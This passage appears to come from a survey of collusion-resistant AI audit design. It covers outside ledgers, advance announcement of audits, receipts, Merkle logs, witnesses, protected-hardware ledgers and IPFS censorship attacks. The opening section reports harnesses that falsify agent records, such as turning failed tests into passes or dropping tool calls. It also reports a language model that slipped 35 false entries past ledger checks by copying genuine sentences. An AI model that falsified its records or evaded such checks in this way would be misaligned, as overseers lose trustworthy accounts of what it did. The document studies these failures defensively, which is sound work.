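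The hash chain was bound to fail, since it covers whatever the harness writes. The 28 detections are not strong evidence either, because Dai and colleagues knew in advance what was false. Their later tests are more informative:

| Records compared with the outside ledger | False records found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's 28 false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
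| Runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Dai and colleagues disclosed that they added some of them after reading the second model's records, which cut the false alarms from 37 to 1. They fixed every rule in advance for the third model, so the last row is the most trustworthy.

Reading the records carefully was a poor substitute for using the ledger. When asked outright whether records were faithful, one language model rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. Gaps can also arise without tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

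The experiment used short programming tasks, and the researchers ran the ledger themselves. It shows that an honest outside recorder can expose a dishonest harness, but it did not include verifiers who collude with the recorder.

### Announcing every audit beforehand

To prevent selective reporting, an audit's organiser can publish the plan before the audit begins. Medical journals have long required this for clinical trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites that precedent and PREP-eval, a similar protocol for AI evaluations.

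The plan has to fix everything that someone could later adjust, including small technical choices. The studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) generally registered their population, main outcome, budget and stopping rule before the first call to a model, and the paper labels one unregistered analysis as exploratory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that details of the testing software can produce an audit's conclusion without being visible in the published figures. When they applied a six-point check to their own audit of two models, none of the results qualified as confirmed.

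The lender's announcement would name version 4, all loan decisions in March, the 5-point tolerance, the sample size and the seven verifiers. The lender could no longer drop the mortgages unnoticed. It could still repeat the audit, but readers would see ten announcements and one published pass.

Some repeats are legitimate. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), an automated audit failed because a program searched for records in the wrong place. The paper reports the original failure next to the corrected verdict, so readers can judge the explanation.

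Even if audits must be announced in advance, a lender can audit itself privately, discover that its car loans pass, and then announce an audit of car loans. A regulator can prevent this by setting the scope itself, unless it is part of the coalition. Whoever keeps the list of announcements could also delete or backdate them. If organisers are allowed to publish only a hash of the audit plan, to keep test questions secret, a coalition could submit hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the plan that gave the result it wanted. Every hashed plan therefore needs a date by which the organiser must reveal it.

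### Numbered assignments with deadlines

An announcement is more useful if each verifier has a numbered assignment and a deadline, because a missing report then leaves a visible gap. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, numbers its records and treats missing evidence as a separate outcome from failure. A missing report does not prove that the lender failed, but it cannot count as a pass.

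A missing result also needs a consequence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that, until the audit meeting takes place, work that auditors have been unable to assess should face the same restrictions as work that failed, so the party under audit gains nothing by delaying.

In a committee, a rule that one missing report blocks a pass lets a single colluder working for a competitor hold up an honest lender by staying silent. The organiser could draw a replacement, but a coalition working for a dishonest lender can exploit that too. If the coalition holds three of the seven seats and makes an honest verifier's report disappear, the replacement comes from the other 93 names on the register. Because 27 of those are colluders, the coalition has a 29% chance of gaining a fourth seat. A colluding organiser can do more damage, for example by leaving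 an assignment off the list or giving two verifiers the same number.

### Receipts held by the other side

When a report is missing, the verifier may claim to have filed it and the store may deny receiving it. A signed receipt from the store settles the dispute. The verifier's own note that it sent the report doesn't prove that the store received it, and Abak's protocol likewise treats sending and receiving as separate facts.

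Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, designed receipts for a service that searches private documents for many customer accounts:

1. Before the audit period, the provider publishes a hash of its privacy settings and the dates covered, so that it cannot renegotiate them later.
2. For each search, it adds an entry to a Merkle tree and gives the account a signed receipt. This contains hashes of the question and the results, the entry's position and the tree's current root.
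3. At the end, accounts hand their receipts to a verifier. A receipt without a matching entry proves that the ledger is wrong.

Burnat assumes that at least one honest account submits its receipts. But one honest account can expose only the loss of its own entries, so a provider that knows which accounts are colluding can delete their entries without being detected.

Receipts fail if both sides of an exchange collude. The store can drop a verifier's honest report and pay the verifier to destroy the receipt. It can also refuse to issue a receipt, in which case the verifier's best option is to publish a hash of its report elsewhere before the deadline. A verifier that never files a report gets no receipt. Gopalakrishna raises this problem for agents that check each other's proofs, because a compromised agent could check a proof, act on it and never log it. He suggests that checkers send signed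 receipts to a shared log, but this works only if a compromised agent cannot act without sending one.

Applicants can also hold receipts. If the lender signs and numbers each decision letter, a refused applicant can use the letter to prove that they are missing from the lender's list.

### Recorders at another point in the data path

An independent recorder needs no cooperation from the person who wants to hide something, but what it can capture depends on where it is placed. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the log of traffic to the model also showed passes. A separate log of the computer's processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it included the exit code, a number showing whether a program succeeded.

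The lender's credit bureau can similarly reveal missing applications, but not whether the lender approved them. A refused application produces no payment for a bank to record, so the auditor would also need the applicants' letters. The bureau would have no record of applications that skipped the credit check.

The recorder also has to identify who acted. In the email case, the gateway shows four emails, but the agent's log shows only three. Since a person may have used the same account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

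A coalition that includes the recorder defeats this defence. Abak points out that two signing keys do not make two independent parties, because one person can hold both. One remedy is to check the record against another copy. Dai and colleagues compared 708 entries in their ledger with the copies that the model's provider had kept, and all of them matched. To defeat this check, the coalition would also need the provider's help.

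Someone who knows the comparison rules may also be able to evade them. When Dai and colleagues gave a language model their rules, it got 35 false entries accepted by copying genuine sentences from the same record. A stricter rule that matched each ledger entry only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records in one format.

### Five reports from seven verifiers

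Suppose the lender's seven verifiers have finished, and the store contains five reports that all put the gap at 3 points. What a reader can infer depends on the defences in place:

| Defences | What the reader can infer |
|---|---|
| None | Five verifiers reported a pass. There may have been five verifiers or fifty. |
| Advance announcement | Two named verifiers are missing. They may have missed the deadline, or someone may have removed their reports. |
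| Receipts | If an excluded verifier comes forward, its receipt proves that the store dropped a report. The reader cannot tell how many others stayed quiet. |
| Both | The reader knows which two reports to ask for, and a receipt for either proves that the store dropped it. Without one, the verifier may have filed nothing, sold its silence or never received a receipt. |

Without an announcement, the coalition can pick five of its 30 members and publish their reports. If the organiser has announced a random draw of seven verifiers, the coalition needs at least five of the seats to produce five false passes, assuming that every honest verifier would find the 15-point gap. The coalition gets five or more seats in 2.4% of draws.

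The two missing reports still greatly weaken the evidence that the lender is fair. Suppose each verifier has a 5% chance of missing the deadline for ordinary reasons, and the coalition can suppress any honest report. Seven passes would then be about 7,900 times as likely with a fair lender as with an unfair one. Five passes and two missing reports would be only about 2.4 times as likely, because a coalition with five seats would produce that pattern by suppressing the two honest reports.

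If the two missing verifiers produce receipts and reports of a 15-point gap, the reader knows that the store removed both dissenting reports and has good reason to distrust the other five. Under a majority rule, however, the lender still passes by five votes to two. To overturn that verdict, the regulator would have to treat the proven removal as grounds for another audit, with a different store and a new committee.

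## What happens when the shared storage is compromised

A coalition can also attack reports after they reach the shared store. It may run the store, bribe its operator or interfere with the network readers use to reach it, even long after the audit has ended.

### What the ledger holds and what the store holds

In TRUST, Huang and colleagues store the encrypted evidence on IPFS, where a file's address comes from its hash. They put only those addresses and short records, such as verdicts, on the blockchain. Several IPFS nodes pin the important files, meaning the nodes are set to keep them.

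The same arrangement for the lender would put seven signed verdicts and seven hashes on the ledger. The applications, the model's answers and the calculations would go into the store.

Encryption adds another weakness, because losing the keys is as bad as losing the files. TRUST divides its keys so that any k of n holders can recover one, which prevents a small group from reading the evidence. Suppose seven people hold shares of a key and three of them collude. If k is 3, they can read the applicants' data. If k is 5, they can make the evidence unreadable by withholding their shares, because the other four holders cannot recover the key. Only a k of 4 prevents both.

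### Hash chains and how to defeat them

If R1, R2 and R3 are reports and H is the hash function, a hash chain links them like this:

c1 = H(R1), c2 = H(c1, R2), c3 = H(c2, R3).

Suppose R2 reports a gap of 15 points and somebody changes the entry to 3. The entry no longer matches c2, and changing c2 to match makes c3 wrong.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) built a chain of this kind for records of AI-assisted decisions. A test program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, with 500 trials for each type of change, and checking the chain exposed all 2,000 changes. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani points out that the chain's design guarantees perfect detection in these trials, so they mainly confirm that the chain was implemented correctly.

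The trials did not include an attacker who controls the store and recalculates every hash after altering an entry. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds, and the new chain would pass every check. Cutting off the latest entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is valid without any recalculation.

Verifiers' signatures give a little protection. An attacker who controls the store cannot alter an honest verifier's report and sign it as that verifier, but can delete the report without needing a signature. A colluding verifier can also sign a replacement for its own report.

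The remedy, which Nakrani leaves to future work, is to publish the latest hash somewhere the store's operator cannot change it. If c3 is on a blockchain, the operator cannot feasibly construct a different chain that ends in c3. This protects only the entries that existed when c3 was published. If the store publishes its latest hash every midnight, the operator still has 15 hours to rewrite a report that arrives at 9 a.m., unless the verifier holds a signed receipt.

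### Logs that can prove they have only grown

A reader comparing a chain with a hash published last month has to work through every entry added since then, but a log built as a Merkle tree takes far less work to check. An inclusion proof, like the one for report R3 in the first section, shows that the log contains a particular entry. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older version, unchanged and in the same order.

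Suppose the regulator saves the root of the lender's log on Monday, when it holds four reports:

r4 = H(h12, h34).

Two more reports arrive on Tuesday. The new root is

r6 = H(r4, h56), where h56 = H(h5, h6).

The store sends the regulator h56 as the consistency proof. The regulator combines it with the saved r4 and checks that the result equals r6. If the store had changed or removed R2, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to r4, and the store could not feasibly find a value of h56 that passed the check. Most consistency proofs need a few more hashes than this one, but about 20 are enough for a log of a million entries.

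*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) uses such a log in a system that lets people see who has requested their medical or telephone records. One of the system's two prototypes runs on Trillian, software that generalises Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. These logs let a website's owner notice if somebody else has obtained a certificate in the website's name.

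### Five attacks on the lender's store

Suppose the lender's log holds seven reports. Five colluders report a gap of 3 points, and two honest verifiers report a gap of 15. The store's operator belongs to the coalition and has five ways to deal with the honest reports.

Compromised storage could change a stored figure from 15 to 3. Anyone who has the original hash will notice the mismatch, but the hash does not reveal the original figure.

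A compromised store could delete a report and rebuild the log. It can then no longer prove that the report is in the log, and the log's new root is inconsistent with any root that readers saved earlier.

An attacker who controls the storage could restore a version from before the honest reports arrived, which is called a rollback. Every entry in that version is genuine, as is the signature on its root, so a first-time reader has no reason to suspect anything.

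In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the stored reports, showing the regulator all seven and the applicants only the five passes. The operator adds new reports to each version without changing earlier ones, so each group's consistency proofs succeed.

Finally, the operator could leave every hash in place but refuse to hand over the applications behind the honest reports. The inclusion and consistency proofs would still work, because they need only the hashes.

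| Attack | What exposes it | Who can notice | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an entry | The content does not match its hash | Anyone with the original hash or an earlier root | The original content |
| Deleting an entry | Inclusion and consistency proofs fail | Anyone with a root that covered the entry | The entry |
| Rollback | A newer signed root exists | Readers who have seen a newer root or insist on a recent one | Entries made after the restored version |
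| Split view | Two signed roots conflict | Readers or witnesses who compare roots | Confidence in every entry since the versions diverged |
| Withholding data | A request for the data fails | Anyone who asks, though they cannot tell refusal from a breakdown | The evidence behind the verdict |

The losses in the last column are permanent only if nobody else has a copy. If somebody does, the surviving hashes can show that the copy is genuine.

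### Witnesses and readers who compare copies

Readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they have received, a practice called gossip. Hicks and colleagues explain that the operator signs every root, so conflicting roots are cryptographic proof that it showed different versions. No later entry can reconcile the two histories, so to hide the split the operator must keep the two groups of readers apart permanently. A single exchange between a regulator and an applicant would expose it, even years later.

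Few applicants will compare roots, so a log can use witnesses to do it for them. A witness keeps the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't read the reports, so they have little work to do, but their signatures are not evidence that the reports are true.

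In Abak's protocol for recording AI decisions, the witness's signed statement includes a timestamp as well as the latest entry's number and hash. The timestamp limits rollbacks. A reader who rejects statements more than a day old will not accept last month's log, but might still accept an outdated version from this morning.

Witnesses can collude with the operator too. Suppose there are seven witnesses, and readers require five signatures. Three colluding witnesses sign both versions of the log. The operator shows one version to two of the four honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two, so each version collects five signatures. With n witnesses, of whom f collude, and q required signatures, a split view is impossible if

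2q > n + f.

Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder, but it also makes obstruction easier, because colluding witnesses can refuse to sign anything. The table gives the chance of each if the seven witnesses come from the lender's register, where 30 of the 100 verifiers collude:

| Signatures required | Colluders needed for a split view | Chance of that many | Colluders needed to block the log | Chance of that many |
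|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 92.5% | 4 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 35% | 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.4% | 2 | 68% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.01% | 1 | 92.5% |

Requiring six signatures is probably the best choice here, because a blocked log is at least visible. Recruiting witnesses from outside the register, such as regulators in other countries, would be better still.

Comparing roots remains useful even when enough witnesses collude to sign two versions. If readers require five of seven signatures, at least three witnesses must have signed both, and readers can identify them from their signatures.

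### A ledger that keeps its latest state in protected hardware

Another approach prevents the operator from changing the log's latest state. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system for AI services that process private data inside protected hardware. The service may send out a user's data only after recording what it will send, to whom and why. A separate ledger keeps these declarations so the user can inspect them later.

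The ledger's program also runs in protected hardware, where it keeps its secret keys and the latest state of the log. It stores the encrypted records outside, on machines that the provider controls. A user checks them in three steps:

1. The user sends the ledger a new random number.
2. The ledger signs a reply containing that number and the position, n, of the user's latest record.
3. The user collects records 1 to n, each with signed evidence of its content and position.

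An altered record fails the signature check, and a missing one leaves a gap. If the provider restores an older copy of the storage, the records stop before n. An old reply contains the wrong random number, so the provider can't reuse it.

Protected hardware alone does not prevent a split view. A provider could run two copies of the ledger program, record declarations in one and show users the other. Both would pass the hardware's check, since both run the right program. CORDE therefore gives each ledger its own key. Before sending any data, the user confirms which ledger the AI service writes to, and later accepts records only from that ledger. Shiina and colleagues leave open how users learn the right key, although they suggest publishing it in a separate transparency log. If a coalition could give different users different keys, it could bring back the split view.

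In tests, all 13,402 requests that an AI agent sent to outside tools matched a declaration. The reader program rejected altered and missing records, replays of old versions, and records from another log. Declarations increased the agent's time per task by 0.44%. Shiina and colleagues describe these tests as evidence about the implementation, not a formal security proof.

The design can fail in several ways:

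- If the ledger's machines crash, it can lose the keys and the latest state. CORDE runs on several machines to survive individual crashes, three of them in the tests.
- New declarations stop if too few machines remain for a quorum, the number that must agree on each entry.
- If the machines needed for a quorum are gone for good, CORDE does not rebuild the ledger from the outside storage. A replacement ledger has a new key, so it cannot pass as the old one, and requests for the old records fail.
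- If the operator can copy the running program or return it to an earlier state inside the hardware, the rollback check no longer works. CORDE assumes that this is impossible.

CORDE also assumes that the provider will avoid any attack that causes a visible error, because users would lose trust. This is reasonable for a company that depends on its customers' goodwill, but less convincing for the lender, which might prefer an unexplained crash to seven readable reports. A coalition that ran all the machines could switch them off and call it an accident. Shiina and colleagues suggest that each user could keep a mirror of the records, which would also protect the lender's applicants.

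### How files disappear from IPFS

Spreading files over many computers does not necessarily protect them from a single hostile operator. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025) explains that IPFS has no mechanism to keep a file online after its uploader deletes it or disconnects. Other nodes keep temporary copies of files they request, but somebody has to pin a file, or pay a service to do so, to keep it for longer. *A Private IPFS Data Sanctuary for Verifiable Digital Collection Objects* (2026) likewise warns that a file's address does not guarantee its survival, and calls for independent backups.

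Even a pinned file can become impossible to find. A reader first queries the nodes it is already connected to. If none has the file, the reader consults a directory spread across the network. The 20 nodes whose identifiers are closest to the file's address record which nodes hold it.

Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023) attacked this directory in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*. They generated node identifiers until they had enough that were closer to a file's address than any honest node's. New records about the file then went to their fake nodes, which discarded them, and the old records expired within 48 hours. In tests on the live network, using only their own files, about 45 fake nodes hid a chosen file with 99% success for about $4. The holder still had the file and its hash was still correct, but readers could not find out who had it.

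TRUST makes this attack easier by publishing the addresses on a blockchain, where a coalition can look up exactly which ones to target.

Sridhar and colleagues also proposed a defence. If an unusual number of identifiers cluster around an address, the holder sends its records to every node in a wider area, which should include about 20 honest ones. The defence detected 99% of attacks on the live network, raised false alarms in 4% of cases, and defeated every attack it detected.

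Two years later, de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025), in *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, found a way around that defence. They placed fake nodes less conspicuously and had them return false records of who held the file. The main IPFS program stopped searching after collecting ten records, so ten false ones could end the search before it reached a true one. The attack hid files completely from the latest version of the program at the time, and succeeded in about 80% of searches against the earlier defence. The researchers then proposed always sending records to the wider area, without waiting for signs of an attack. Combined with searches along separate paths, this defeated both attacks in their tests.

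A regulator connected directly to someone who holds the evidence does not need the directory, but an attacker can also block that connection. The internet consists of more than 77,000 separately run networks, and a malicious one can drop the traffic that passes through it or attract more by announcing false routes. Matter and Tran (2025) simulated such attacks in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* and found that a single network could block 75% of files for more than 57% of the nodes that requested them. When all IPFS nodes helped to replicate each other's files, the expected share of blocked requesters fell to about 20%.

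The attacker could hide only 0.5% to 8% of files from everyone. In most cases some readers would still get the file, which creates a problem similar to a split view. The regulator might download the evidence against the lender while an applicant in another country finds nothing, and both would be reporting honestly.

Files can also disappear, or seem to, without an attack. *Dude, where's my NFT?* (2022) examined 254 digital artworks whose files were on IPFS. It checked the directory every six hours for a week and found no holder listed for 33 of the file addresses. A separate check at another time, which did not rely on the directory alone, failed for only seven. *Do NFTs' Owners Really Possess their Assets?* (2022) found that a file could be available through one gateway and unavailable through another at the same moment. It repeated its requests over six months to avoid counting temporary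 failures as losses. A regulator should likewise try several routes over several days before concluding that the lender's evidence is gone.

### More copies, and checks that they still exist

Keeping several copies is the simplest protection. *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026) models how much it helps. If each provider is available with probability a, at least one of k copies is available with probability

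1 − (1 − a)^k.

Data stored with one provider that is online 98% of the time is available 98% of the time, and keeping a copy with a second such provider raises availability to 99.96%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that providers fail independently, which may not hold when providers collude, because they can all go offline together.

Suppose randomly chosen members of the lender's register hold the copies. With two copies, the formula gives a 0.04% risk of losing access to both, but there is an 8.8% chance that colluders hold both. The chance that colluders hold every copy falls to 2.5% with three copies and 0.19% with five.

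Erasure coding can protect a file better than full copies can for the same amount of storage. It turns the file into many pieces, and any large enough group of them can restore the original. If ten members each hold one piece and any four pieces are enough, the pieces take up 2.5 times as much space as the file. The coalition can block recovery only if it holds at least seven pieces, which happens in 0.7% of random draws. Three full copies take up more space and are more than three times as likely to end up entirely with the coalition.

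Holders may also secretly delete their copies and keep the payment. To check for this, an auditor can divide each file into blocks, save the Merkle root, and request randomly chosen blocks at unexpected times. The holder must return each block with a proof that it matches the root. If the holder has deleted 10% of the blocks, 30 requests have a 96% chance of exposing the deletion.

Random requests are unlikely to catch a coalition that deletes only one report. If the store holds 10,000 reports of equal size, 30 requests have a 0.3% chance of sampling the missing one. The auditor should therefore test each report separately, or apply erasure coding to the whole store so that the coalition must delete a large part of it to destroy any report.

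Colluding holders can also share a single copy and all use it to answer the tests. Encrypting each holder's copy differently and withholding the keys prevents this. But a holder who passes every test can still refuse to hand over the file when a court asks for it.

### A true accusation that nobody can prove

Suppose an honest verifier tests the lender with 300 private applications and finds the gap of 15 points. It puts the applications and the lender's signed answers in the store, and a hash of both on the ledger. Two years later, an applicant sues the lender, but the store has deleted the files.

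The ledger is still intact. It shows that on a certain day the verifier signed a report of a 15-point gap and committed to some evidence. But nobody can reconstruct 300 applications from a hash, so nobody can recalculate the gap. The court can't distinguish the report from one that a competitor paid for. The honest verifier also can't win a dispute by recomputation, which needs the inputs.

If the verifier had kept its own copy of the evidence, anyone could check that copy against the hash, and deleting the shared copy would have achieved nothing. But the evidence is other people's loan applications, and privacy rules may have required the verifier to delete its copy.

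Hicks and colleagues describe a similar problem with telephone records in British criminal cases. A telephone company can confirm that records are genuine, unless it has deleted them before the trial. If the police keep their copy, a hash in a public log would let them prove it is genuine even after the company has closed.

Anyone setting a rule for missing evidence has to consider who benefits from the loss. If verdicts stand when their evidence disappears, the lender's coalition can delete the evidence for the two honest reports and keep its five passes. If verdicts lapse instead, a coalition working for a competitor can cancel an honest lender's pass by deleting the evidence for it. A reasonable compromise is for the lender to keep the evidence for its pass and the regulator to copy the evidence behind every adverse report as soon as it arrives, so that each side has what it will need.

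### Separating storage from signing

A party can most easily destroy evidence against it when it also stores that evidence. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026) describes this problem in companies where each team publishes its own data. The audit evidence often sits in the same cloud account that produced the error, so the team can delete it, deliberately or by accident. Khan's design uses three accounts: a Producer writes the data, an independent Steward keeps the proofs about it so that the Producer cannot delete them alone, and a Publisher makes the data available to readers.

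The Publisher releases the data only if a proof shows that the rows written match the rows the Producer declared. In tests on up to a million rows, the check caught all 8,000 injected faults. These faults were errors in the data, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the check works against a Steward who colludes with the Producer.

For the lender, one organisation could store the evidence, a second could sign the log's roots, and the regulator could keep another copy of the evidence. The storage operator could still alter a report, but it could not sign a new root to match. The signer could sign a false root, but it would need the storage operator to supply matching records. To get an alteration past every check, the two would have to collude, and they would probably need several witnesses to join them.

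The storage operator can still delete a file, because deletion needs nobody's signature. Only the regulator's separate copy protects against that. The smart contract could make this copy a requirement by withholding the verdict until both the storage operator and the regulator have signed a statement that they hold the evidence.

If each of two independent organisations has a 30% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 9%. Separate accounts within one company offer less protection, because a single administrator may be able to delete data from both.
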